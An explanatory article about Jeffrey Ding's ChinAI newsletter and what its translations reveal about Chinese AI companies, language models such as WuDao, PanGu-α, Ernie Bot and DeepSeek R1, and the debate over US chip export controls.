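# ChinAI's coverage of Chinese AI companies and large language models

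## What ChinAI is and what its first company reports found

ChinAI is a roughly weekly English-language newsletter in which the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence and comments on it. Ding started it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford and had sent out more than 360 issues by the summer of 2026. Many issues cover what Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and numerous start-ups are building, whom they hire, which chips they use and who buys their products.

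Much of this coverage is relevant to how far Chinese AI companies trail the leading American ones. Analysts now usually judge this by comparing large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The most capable models at a given time make up the frontier. China's lag is the time between a leading US model and the first Chinese model that performs as well on the same tests. The lag depends partly on compute, the chips and processing time used to train or run a model. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download, run and adapt.

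Ding's academic work gives a reason to doubt that the lag is the right measure. Ding argued in a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that analysts give too much weight to a country's ability to invent and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy. In 2018, though, hardly anyone was comparing language models, and ChinAI's first company reports dealt with advertising algorithms, facial recognition and police databases.

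### How an issue comes together

Ding was born in Shanghai, moved to Iowa City at three, and kept up his Chinese at weekend school and then in a university degree. He told the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he became an intern at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI after seeing that it preferred applicants who knew Chinese. While writing a report there, he found a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Few Western analysts were familiar with such texts. He began emailing translated chapters to about ten people, and the emails grew into the newsletter. It had about 8,500 readers shortly before its third anniversary. In *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, Ding put the 2022 total above 10,000, including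 just over 180 who paid. He now teaches at George Washington University.

Readers who pay get little extra, since everyone receives the same issues. Their payments work like donations to the *Guardian* or Wikipedia, and part of the money goes to outside contributors. Ding describes the *ChinAI Newsletter* as a bet that Chinese people writing in Chinese know the most about many questions concerning Chinese AI.

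The bet depends on more AI news being translated into Chinese than out of it. In his review of the newsletter's first year, which the technology site TechNode republished in 2019, Ding observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western AI news within a day or two, whether a DeepMind result or an op-ed by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media. Very little was translated from Chinese into English. This was his impression from reading both presses every week, and he gave no count of articles. But Michael Chui, who hosted him on the McKinsey podcast, had also seen how quickly Chinese translations appear. Chinese versions of his institute's English reports were on the social network Weibo before the institute could finish its own translations.

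Ding finds articles by following technology sites such as Xinzhiyuan, Jiqizhixin and Leiphone, and by subscribing to public accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. In Pandaily's *China AI with Jeff Ding* (2020), he compared Leiphone to *MIT Technology Review*. About every seven to ten issues, he publishes an "Around the Horn" issue that previews ten articles from roughly the past week, with a line on each outlet. Readers vote by email or comment for the article he should translate next, and paying subscribers' votes count for more. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, issue #365, included a roundtable on why people return companion robots, a think tank's safety tests of AI agents, and users' reactions when the chatbot Doubao introduced paid tiers.

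The vote only partly limits Ding's control over selection. He draws up the shortlist himself, and with 26 such roundups in 365 issues, readers have chosen at most about one feature in fourteen. In 2022 he wrote that newsletters dominated by a single voice can do harm if they grow too big, because the aim is a more diverse set of perspectives on Chinese AI. He has responded by bringing in other translators, though he first did so for medical reasons. In *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, Ding (2019) explained that severe neck pain had made him stop producing 10,000-word translations every week.

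The chosen article becomes the issue's feature translation. Ding told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that he pastes every text into Google Translate and then corrects it line by line, looking up idioms in a dictionary. He puts the result in a public Google document that anyone can comment on. The document for Zhang's *Midfield contest between large models*, a Leiphone article, opens with a notice that the translation is informal and unofficial. Most features are complete translations. One exception, the 2019 conference dispatch, combined an anonymous contributor's notes with extracts from speeches and slides, so a reader without Chinese had no way to judge what the contributor had left out.

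The newsletter itself carries a summary with context, quotations and Ding's takeaways, in which he tests the source's claims. At that 2019 conference, the research dean of the Beijing Academy of AI, which the city government set up, credited the academy with releasing the world's largest object-detection data set. Ding looked up the paper behind the data set and found that it came from Megvii, a facial-recognition company, whose chief scientist had supervised the work. The academy was one of the funders. Ding wrote that he was skeptical of the academy's "value-add to leading-edge technical research."

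Checks like this help catch boasting but do much less to make up for what the Chinese press cannot print. Ding acknowledged to Wiblin and Harris that foreign correspondents get stories unavailable in censored Chinese media. He defended his method by pointing to the volume of Chinese coverage, saying that a German who wanted to understand Silicon Valley would not rely on the three reporters *Der Spiegel* might have there. That argument is good for subjects on which Chinese journalists compete freely, such as hiring, products and corporate infighting, but poor for subjects that censors keep out of every outlet.

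Machine translation might let English readers do without Ding altogether. He addressed this in 2024 in *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, issue #258, by translating an essay by a professional translator. She had given Google Translate and ChatGPT an English sentence stating that there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but both Chinese translations said that there was evidence, though it was limited. She compared machine translation to McDonald's, which has not put the world's other restaurants out of business. Ding agreed, and ranked ChinAI well below Michelin-starred restaurants, comparing it to the noodle soup from a "hole-in-the-wall shop which all the locals swear by."

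This is a weak defence of accuracy, because the essay's examples are translated from English into Chinese, the opposite of ChinAI's direction, the software has since improved, and Ding's own drafts begin in Google Translate. By June 2025 the Chinese business magazine Caixin was publishing AI translations of its own reporting, including Liu and Guan (2025) in *In-Depth*, with a warning that they might contain errors. The noodle shop example implies a stronger defence. Locals go there because someone has already worked out where to eat, and a reader facing thousands of machine-translated articles still needs to know which ones to trust. Ding has never claimed that the project is permanent, and told McKinsey Global Institute, "Once that asymmetry is gone, there's no use for me."

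### Tencent's data and the missing foundations

When the newsletter started, Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, according to headlines. Ding complained that few people had examined the companies' technical work. Li Guofei, who is well regarded among Chinese investors, was one of the few who had, and his essay on Tencent drew on interviews with insiders.

Tencent could not combine data from its different services well, according to Li, even though it should have been the model case for the popular claim that China would win at AI because it had the most data. Advertising algorithms predict what people will respond to from their past behavior, and they improve when a company combines records from different services. But Tencent's departments treated customer data as their "private property". The department responsible for WeChat's advertising algorithms was outside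 the WeChat group and had no access to the WeChat team's data. As a result, Tencent's user profiles were still "very imprecise". The engineers working only on better algorithms were also "pitifully few".

The essay raised a problem for Ding's earlier work. His 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* had an index that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's and used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data. By late 2019 he had rejected the phone-user measure, pointing out that it was little help in judging who leads in self-driving cars. Li's account extends the criticism to advertising, where Tencent's users are the relevant ones but their number is still a poor guide to the data an engineer can access.

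Li's essay is good evidence that Tencent was weaker than its size suggested, but it doesn't show how far Tencent was behind Google or Facebook, if at all. Li relied on unnamed sources at a single company and, in the findings Ding reported, made no comparison with American firms, which may also have had feuding departments.

"Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI," an article on the technology news and commentary platform Huxiu, argued more broadly that China's four technology giants (Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent) had fostered a top-heavy industry, with plenty of applications but few companies making the underlying chips and deep learning frameworks. A framework is a software library that engineers use to build and train neural networks. A company that controls a popular framework benefits from outside improvements to it and can more easily recruit people who already know how to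 use it.

Other material Ding used supports the diagnosis. A Chinese white paper he had translated attributed 66 percent of open-source AI software to the United States. In 2020 he noted that the facial-recognition company SenseTime trained its systems on processors from the American firm Nvidia and ran the finished models on chips from Qualcomm, another American firm. But Baidu and Huawei, the two companies Huxiu praised, also appeared to have attracted few users for their AI frameworks. Ding recalled that in a 2021 survey of people working in computer vision, only about 3 percent said they would use Chinese frameworks such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle or Huawei's MindSpore.

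Huxiu had a point if "doing AI" means owning the underlying tools. Its title is less fair if the phrase also covers applying American software to Chinese problems, which may matter more for economic growth. The complaint was still being made in 2025, when Ding, in *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, translated a piece arguing that the country's internet companies were becoming marginal in AI and hiding their inaction behind propaganda. That same summer, Liu and Guan reported that Alibaba and Tencent had begun a new round of investment in large models.

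The Tencent and Huxiu pieces led Ding to one of the main lessons of his first year, that Western observers consistently overstate Chinese AI capabilities. *MIT Technology Review* published five of his lessons in 2019, after 48 issues of ChinAI. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) repeated them and expected four to hold for at least that year, doubting only the one about research collaboration between China and the US. The lesson on hype was a fair answer to headlines about spending, but it also relies on Chinese self-criticism, which needs discounting like any other source. Ding has remarked that interest groups like to say their country is falling behind, because it helps them ask for money. That applies to Chinese writers lamenting the state of Chinese chips as much as to Americans warning about China.

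### Facial recognition in Xinjiang

Ding thought Chinese companies were ahead in one field, facial recognition for surveillance. In his first-year review, he cited a ranking by the Chinese consultancy Yiou in which security firms were the largest group among the top 100 AI companies. He argued that the government wanted AI for social control as well as growth, which made the police an important customer.

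The detailed evidence came from issue #11, *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, in which Ding translated articles about an August 2017 security fair in Urumqi, the regional capital. Megvii attracted attention there and had apparently become an official technical support unit of the region's Public Security Video Laboratory. Bitmain, better known for bitcoin-mining hardware, was promoting its AI chips. Coverage of both companies used the official phrase about Xinjiang's "long-term peace and stability". Censorship mattered less here than one might expect, because the companies wanted the publicity. The articles showed which companies were seeking to work with the police but did not cover the people under surveillance.

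Ding cautioned that it is hard to tell what really happens at trade shows, and later added that camera costs, computing power and the limits of facial recognition were all obstacles to tracking people continuously in real time. The 2019 review named both SenseTime and Megvii as involved in Xinjiang but gave specific evidence only about Megvii. A correction to New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China* provides better support for the claim about SenseTime. Citing the journalist Kai Strittmatter, it states that SenseTime, not Megvii, had openly admitted that its software was in use in Xinjiang.

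In October 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted both companies and a third facial-recognition firm, Yitu, barring them from buying American technology without an exemption. Fortune (2019) reported that the department considered the organisations on its list to be implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. The blacklisting supports Ding's decision to cover these companies early, but it does not show how well their systems worked.

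### MiningLamp, eight years on

ChinAI profiled MiningLamp in issue #10, in May 2018. The data-analysis company was selling to public security departments and was nicknamed "China's Palantir", after the American firm whose software is used by armies, spies and police. MiningLamp began in 2014 as an offshoot of an advertising-analysis start-up, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese data mining firm MiningLamp, now a national AI champion*. Ding returned to the company in March 2026 through a long Leiphone essay in issue #352, *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (Ding, 2026), and judged the gap with Palantir "still very very wide".

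The essay's explanation rests mainly on how companies work with their clients, not on the quality of their algorithms. Palantir sends engineers to work inside a client's organisation and learn what it needs, then turns those lessons into standard products. It developed the practice with government agencies and now earns 46 percent of its revenue from businesses. Chinese imitators struggle to copy this. Menglin Li, a vice-president at MiningLamp, told Leiphone that Western companies store data more uniformly because they adopted cloud computing more readily, while MiningLamp's staff spend their first day at a Chinese client working out how its old systems were built. Chinese clients also dislike paying for this kind of work. "No enterprise here would issue a $1 billion contract to a vendor," said Zhang Chi, an industry veteran, especially not for work that is mostly consulting and installation.

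Ding added that, according to Menglin Li, Palantir employees serve as commissioned officers in the US military, an arrangement "almost unimaginable in China". Western readers often assume that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives companies like MiningLamp easy access to the armed forces. An executive whose company trails the one it is modeled on has an obvious interest in blaming the customers. Still, the account of customers' reluctance to pay for consulting comes from a separate source, and if both are right, a better Chinese AI model would not close this gap.

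## Baidu's Ernie Bot and the first Chinese language models, 2020 to 2023

Analysts could compare Chinese and American companies more directly by their language models than by their advertising algorithms or police contracts. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Within two years, several Chinese labs had announced models with more. Western coverage tended to assume that models with more parameters were better, and Ding set out to correct that.

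### WuDao 2.0

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of AI launched WuDao 2.0. Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that the academy called it "the world's largest ever" pre-trained model, with 1.75 trillion parameters. *VentureBeat* described it as ten times larger than GPT-3. *Forbes* ran an article about "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China".

In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), Ding and Jenny Xiao, then a political scientist at Columbia University, called WuDao 2.0 overhyped. The name covered a series of separate models, including an image generator called CogView with 4 billion parameters and a model with 5.3 billion that handled images and text together. The series also included a language model, which had 11 billion parameters in its ordinary version and 198 billion in its "mixture-of-experts" version. The latter sends each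 piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, so its parameter count overstates how much computation it uses. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Ding and Xiao added that WuDao 2.0's developers might have worded test questions differently from OpenAI, which made some of its scores hard to compare with GPT-3's.

Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the project, also described Wu Dao on its English website as one model, the largest of its kind in the world. Journalists writing in English had therefore not made up the single model, and better translation would not have corrected the error. Ding and Xiao caught it by looking for the paper behind the announcement, as Ding had done in 2019 with the academy's data set.

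Ding later overstated the point, saying in June 2023, "No paper was released. There's no public-facing API" (a service through which outside programmers use a model). The criticism is fair for the 1.75-trillion-parameter model that made headlines, but several of the component models had papers. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao had also applied to use the academy's WuDao platform, which they counted among only four publicly accessible Chinese models.

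### Twenty-six models and the compute behind them

WuDao's components were part of a sample of 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Ding and Xiao chose the most significant ones by parameter count and training compute, and recorded who built and paid for each, what data and chips the developers used, and how the model scored. They also interviewed researchers at leading labs and read discussions on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The sample includes image generators as well as language models, one of which had only 345 million parameters and took minutes to train on a single chip.

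They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art, partly because of the models' size and partly because some did well on English tests. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. Government-sponsored labs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen had built or funded many of the models, often supplying the compute. Twelve of the 26 projects discussed ethics or governance, mostly bias, misuse and energy use, although Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, had said that Chinese research organizations typically didn't discuss such issues.

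The argument from model size was the weaker of the two about performance, as Ding and Xiao partly recognized. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model had shown that more training data could matter as much as more parameters, and the race to build larger models slowed. The compute used in training rises with both. It is usually measured in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

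| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | about 3,650 |
| PLUG (April 2021) | Alibaba | 27 billion | about 427 |
| PanGu-α (April 2021) | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 796 |
| Yuan 1.0 (October 2021) | Inspur | 245 billion | 4,095 |

PanGu-α had 18 percent more parameters than GPT-3 but little more than a fifth of the training. Huawei's team stopped after 40 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ding and Xiao saw this as evidence that limited compute had hurt some Chinese models. However, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) report in *PanGu-α* that they started with 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips and moved half of them to other experiments halfway through. The model was still improving when they stopped, and they called it "under-trained". So chips were short, but Huawei also chose to use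 some of them elsewhere, a year and a half before the US export controls of October 2022.

The largest PanGu-α's performance was also hard to compare with GPT-3's, because Zeng and colleagues ran their standard Chinese tests only on two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the full model, they printed samples of its poems, couplets and summaries, and judged about 90 percent of its output acceptable in the genres it handled best.

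The server maker Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 with more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) also reports that the model beat PanGu-α by a wide margin, averaging 27.4 against 10.4 on a Chinese reading test. But the PanGu-α scores are those Zeng and colleagues had published for their 13-billion-parameter version, which is about one-nineteenth the size of Yuan. Ding and Xiao's table repeats that Yuan surpassed PanGu-α without mentioning the size difference. They also credited Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan with about as much training compute as GPT-3, but the figure in their table works out to about an eighth of that. Yuan is therefore better evidence than Titan that a Chinese company could match the compute OpenAI used in 2020.

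Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips but cut the run to 35 days. At the same rate, the full run would have used about 1,460 petaFLOP/s-days, less than half of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao counted the cut as another sign of limited compute. That is plausible, but companies also stop training early when a model is already good enough, and PLUG set a record on the main Chinese test suite.

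Within about a week of PanGu-α's release, Clark (2021) pointed out in the English-language newsletter *Import AI* that Huawei had trained the model on far fewer tokens than OpenAI had used. Two years later, Ding and Xiao added the comparison across labs. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the public was judging Chinese models by talking to them.

### The Ernie Bot test

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to respond. Its chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, without a live demonstration, and Baidu's shares fell sharply, Fortune (2023) reported. Feng (2023) reported in *Baidu’s ChatGPT alternative gets positive reviews for handling of Chinese translations* that the shares jumped 15 percent the next morning, after reviewers praised the chatbot's English-to-Chinese translations.

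The review that Ding translated for ChinAI was much harsher. On March 17, the video reviewer 差评君 (2023), in *Forced to take the field?*, compared Ernie Bot with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days before. The reviewer, whose name means roughly "Mr Bad Review", used contacts to get an internal Baidu account and set out to test six abilities: understanding meaning, keeping up a conversation, logic, coding, playing a character and mathematics.

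The review opened with a trick question about whether Dad and Mom getting married counts as marriage between close relatives. Ernie Bot recited China's law against marrying relatives and listed the genetic risks. GPT-4 answered that parents are not normally related by blood. The reviewer then asked what to do about not having been invited to the parents' wedding. Neither model answered satisfactorily, so the reviewer asked whether the speaker had been born before the wedding. Ernie Bot replied that as a language model it had no consciousness and could not predict things that had not happened.

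The coding task was to write the number puzzle 2048 in JavaScript. The reviewer pasted Ernie Bot's code into ChatGPT, which corrected some errors and wrote that the program still did not look like 2048. When the reviewer asked Ernie Bot to act like a kitten, it dropped the role by its second message. The reviewer concluded that GPT-4 had "essentially beaten" Ernie Bot in every respect.

The test is good evidence that Ernie Bot was worse than GPT-4, but it doesn't show how much worse. The reviewer picked the questions, kept no scores and apparently asked each question only once. ChatGPT was both a contestant and the judge in the coding round. The reviewer also praised ChatGPT's wrong answer to the follow-up about the wedding, which was that if the mother had been pregnant before the wedding, the child was already born. Ding stopped transcribing the video in full just over halfway through,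 before the mathematics questions, so the English version gives only the verdict on those.

The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* described a long Zhihu post by another early user. The user found that, contrary to the video, Ernie Bot remembered earlier parts of a conversation, and that its mathematics might even be better than that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The user gave Ernie Bot 65 out of 100 and GPT-4 90. Both reviewers put GPT-4 clearly ahead, but only the comparison with GPT-3.5 helps measure how far Baidu was behind, because ChatGPT was the product it had set out to match. Li put the gap with ChatGPT at "maybe two months at most".

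In October, Li claimed that a new version was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", and this time he demonstrated it live. Fortune (2023) noted that such models are hard to grade. Li chose the questions and gave the demonstration himself, so it was no better as evidence that Baidu had caught up than the March video had been as evidence that it had lost.

### "Years, not months"

In June 2023, Ding estimated that Chinese labs had produced models that performed as well as GPT-3 on various benchmarks about one and a half to two years after its release. The dates in the study roughly support this. Yuan 1.0 followed GPT-3 by 17 months, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI, followed it by 27. Matsakis (2023) had written that February, in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, that Chinese labs usually followed American ones by one to two years, though she also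 reported a Microsoft executive's view that the US lead was a matter of months.

Xiao and Ding gave a higher estimate of China's lag in an article for a larger audience, written with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, said that China trailed by "years, not months". It cited unnamed Chinese researchers who believed the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Two months earlier, a study by Ding and Xiao had called the best Chinese models "not far behind". That study covered models released up to the end of 2022 and judged them largely by size and benchmarks. The article also drew on Ernie Bot's poor reception, so its higher estimate rests more on private conversations and early reviews than on the study's 26 models.

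Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the Senate that regulation might let China or somebody else make faster progress. In the article, Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that the US was far enough ahead to regulate, and that Chinese developers already faced tighter rules. They compared Chinese labs, which relied on research published abroad, to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and argued that these labs would probably slow down too if American progress slackened.

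The argument depends more on the slipstream comparison than on the number of years. Laws are slow to pass and stay in force for a long time, so lawmakers need to know how fast the gap could close as well as how wide it is. If Chinese labs really depended on following American ones, the US would lose little of its lead by slowing down. But a rider in a slipstream can also save energy and then overtake. The authors allowed that Chinese AI might "yet turn a corner" but didn't say how soon.

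CSET publicized the article with a summary that named only Toner and gave no sign of the argument's connection to ChinAI. The essay *Regulate or Compete?* likewise concluded that the American lead was large enough to allow safety rules. Ding made a related argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. His testimony in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) relied more on diffusion than on the lag between models.

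Later writers have been less relaxed about Chinese AI. American Affairs cited DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as an example of Chinese AI surprising Americans, and called China the only US peer competitor in the field. The estimate that Chinese models were "years, not months" behind also went out of date. Chan testified to a House committee that the top Chinese models lagged by "several months or more".

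### Ding's reasons, and what happened to them

Ding's first explanation for the lag was commercial. He said OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment freely, while Alibaba's research academy and Tencent had to meet targets for making money, so they put staff and compute into their own versions of GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had told Matsakis much the same. But the study by Ding and Xiao also covers the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed nonprofit that appeared to be aiming explicitly at artificial general intelligence and was not first either. Alibaba later released the widely used Qwen models while it was still a business with targets to meet. Commercial pressure may explain why Chinese companies let others go first, but it does not reliably predict how quickly they could follow.

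Among the 26 models, he also found no published equivalent of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Ding thought this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, accounted for much of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He cautioned that the study ended in 2022 and that he might have missed something. Baidu seems to have been using the method, or something close to it, by the time it launched Ernie Bot in March. BestHub's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) vs GPT‑4*, a weak source, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the chatbot's core technologies at launch.

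The absence of a paper was therefore poor evidence of what companies were doing in private. Ding's broader point was that making such methods work takes know-how that isn't in the papers, and Ernie Bot's difficulties are consistent with this. He was less successful at predicting which companies would acquire that know-how. In April 2023 he told The China Project that Baidu's years of experience gave it a crucial advantage. He regarded Inspur as Baidu's closest competitor, but DeepSeek, founded later that year, overtook both.

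Censorship was the reason best supported by evidence at the time. The Chinese government holds companies responsible for politically sensitive content on their services, and nobody can fully predict what a language model will write. Ding expected companies to need a second layer of filtering for the model's answers. Some already filtered the training data. For PanGu-α, Zeng and colleagues discarded any web document that contained more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive words. In February 2023 the chatbot ChatYuan went offline shortly after its launch. Its developer cited "system maintenance", but Global Voices reported that users suspected the chatbot's gloomy analysis of China's economy was to blame.

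These duties caused delays but seem to have done less damage to the models' general ability. According to Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, Ernie Bot was open only to invited users for five months before Baidu released it to the public on August 30, 2023, probably after regulators approved it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later tested leading Chinese chatbots and found that the best were "trailing close behind ChatGPT" on questions that did not trigger censorship. Ding had also suggested that companies might avoid the problem by building tools for businesses instead of chatbots for the public. Some built such tools, but Baidu still released its chatbot to the public.

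Ding's least accurate remark in the June interview was that open-source techniques, which let outsiders find faults and add abilities, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". But his own study listed GLM-130B as an open-source model that users could run on a single server, and it included a Chinese image generator built on the open-source Stable Diffusion. The China Project had also mentioned a smaller open-source model from Tsinghua, ChatGLM-6B, in April. Ding may have meant something narrower, since he was discussing how censorship kept chatbots away from the public, whose use of them would have exposed their faults. Even so, he did not anticipate the open-source approach that many companies were about to take. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, open-weight models "quickly took center stage" as Chinese labs hurried to answer ChatGPT, and many of those labs began by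 building on Llama, which the American company Meta had released.

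## DeepSeek, Huawei and the US chip controls

Llama gave Chinese developers a model to build on, but they still needed chips to train and run models of their own. Nvidia makes the best chips for this. On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted which of them Nvidia could sell in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

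The first rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then modified its chips to stay under the limits, as Gregory Allen, who directs an AI center at CSIS, told a House committee. The H800, for example, was an H100 with slower connections to other chips. Connection speed matters mostly for training, where thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange results. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for connection speed, which made the H800 illegal to sell to China too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated much more slowly than the H100 but had fast memory.

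| Nvidia chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | None allowed since October 2022 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal from 2024 to April 2025, and again from summer 2025 with a 15 percent levy |
| H200 | Legal since January 2026 with a 25 percent fee |

### Ding and Amodei

Ding questioned the controls in *Sour or Sweet Grapes?* (issue #280, September 2024), before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. He called the American approach to the "chip war" unstrategic and argued that the controls might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. A company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use weaker Chinese ones. If it can't, it buys Chinese chips, which helps fund better ones, and its engineers find faults that the chipmaker can fix.

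He made the case again in issue #298 (February 2025), adding that this drawback matters more if AI takes a decade to have its main effects. A ban is most effective in the early years, while China has no substitute. If AI will decide the balance of power within two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten comes too late to matter. If it takes a decade, the US could lose both its sales and its leverage.

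Issue #298 was a reply to comments on DeepSeek by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model on the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million, according to The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, and technology shares were plunging. Many people concluded that the US chip controls had failed.

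Amodei thought DeepSeek had made the chip controls more important. In an essay that Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* summarized, he estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for much less money. But he denied that it had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions. His main concern was future AI. He expected systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that making them would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China couldn't get millions of chips, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

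Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, so he had an interest in the outcome. His argument also assumes that a lack of chips would hold China back. A government that stole a finished model would need far fewer chips, although it would still need many to run the model for large numbers of users. Amodei and Ding disagreed little about the facts on DeepSeek. They differed mainly over how soon AI would matter, and the period Amodei's forecast covers has another year left.

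Others drew the same lesson as Amodei. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls* proposed technology to verify where chips are and a program for whistleblowers who report smuggling. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had lent support to this case by naming the chip bans as the company's problem. A RAND commentary that Longterm Wiki reproduces argued that the controls "haven't had time to bite yet", because China was still running data centers built before the restrictions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued instead that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers into innovations that Americans with plenty of chips had not needed to make.

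R1 is weak evidence for either side. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s and also had a cluster of 50,000 H800s, and that its training cost figure left out chip purchases. If those numbers are roughly right, the company was short of chips only by the standards of the largest American labs. Its success is better evidence about the year when the H800 was legal than about the stricter rules that followed.

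The RAND argument implies that the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as China's older chips fall behind. Ding's argument implies growth at Chinese chipmakers, and both predictions could turn out to be right.

### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI chips rose from roughly 5 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Direction, Not the Floor*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) likewise found that the controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production. But a ban on imports raises the domestic share even if domestic companies sell no more chips than before. China might also have built up its chip industry without the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* points out that China's leaders identified advanced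 chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and have since tried both to buy American chips and to replace them.

Chinese buyers' reaction when Washington relaxed the rules is better evidence for Ding. The US approved sales of the powerful H200 chip on January 13, 2026. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), published by Chinese state media, reported the approval but called the policy unstable. Chinese cloud companies turned the chip down. They complained that the 25 percent fee made buying it more like renting technology, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Boarding*. The *New York Times* reported that nobody in China had bought one. Some companies had already committed to Huawei's chips, and others didn't trust the approval to last. An industry whose supply has been cut off several times may not resume buying when sales are allowed again.

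Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips, though. In June 2026 the Chinese outlet Leiphone reported that big technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's newer B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries, although the controls forbid their sale. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, highlighted the report. The availability of better chips on the black market may therefore partly explain the refusal of the H200.

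Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the policy is slowing China's chip industry "in important ways" without killing it. That is compatible with much of what Ding fears, because Chinese chipmakers can gain customers from the controls while losing access to the foreign equipment they need to make better chips.

### The scramble to run R1

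In early 2025, ChinAI's translations covered Chinese companies' struggles to run R1 well. The model was open-weight, so any company with the chips could offer it to customers.

Issue #301 translated a test of R1's stability on 18 platforms. Finadium's *DeepSeek-R1 stability on 3rd party platforms* reported that the American services Perplexity, together.ai and Poe performed better than two Chinese ones, SiliconFlow's professional edition and Luchen Tech Cloud. Ding applied his often-repeated argument about diffusion, suggesting that America's AI industry might gain more from R1 than China's would. The test shows why a Chinese invention need not benefit China most, but it was preliminary and the comparison rests on a handful of services. It also can't distinguish a lasting shortage of chips from a few weeks of excess demand for R1.

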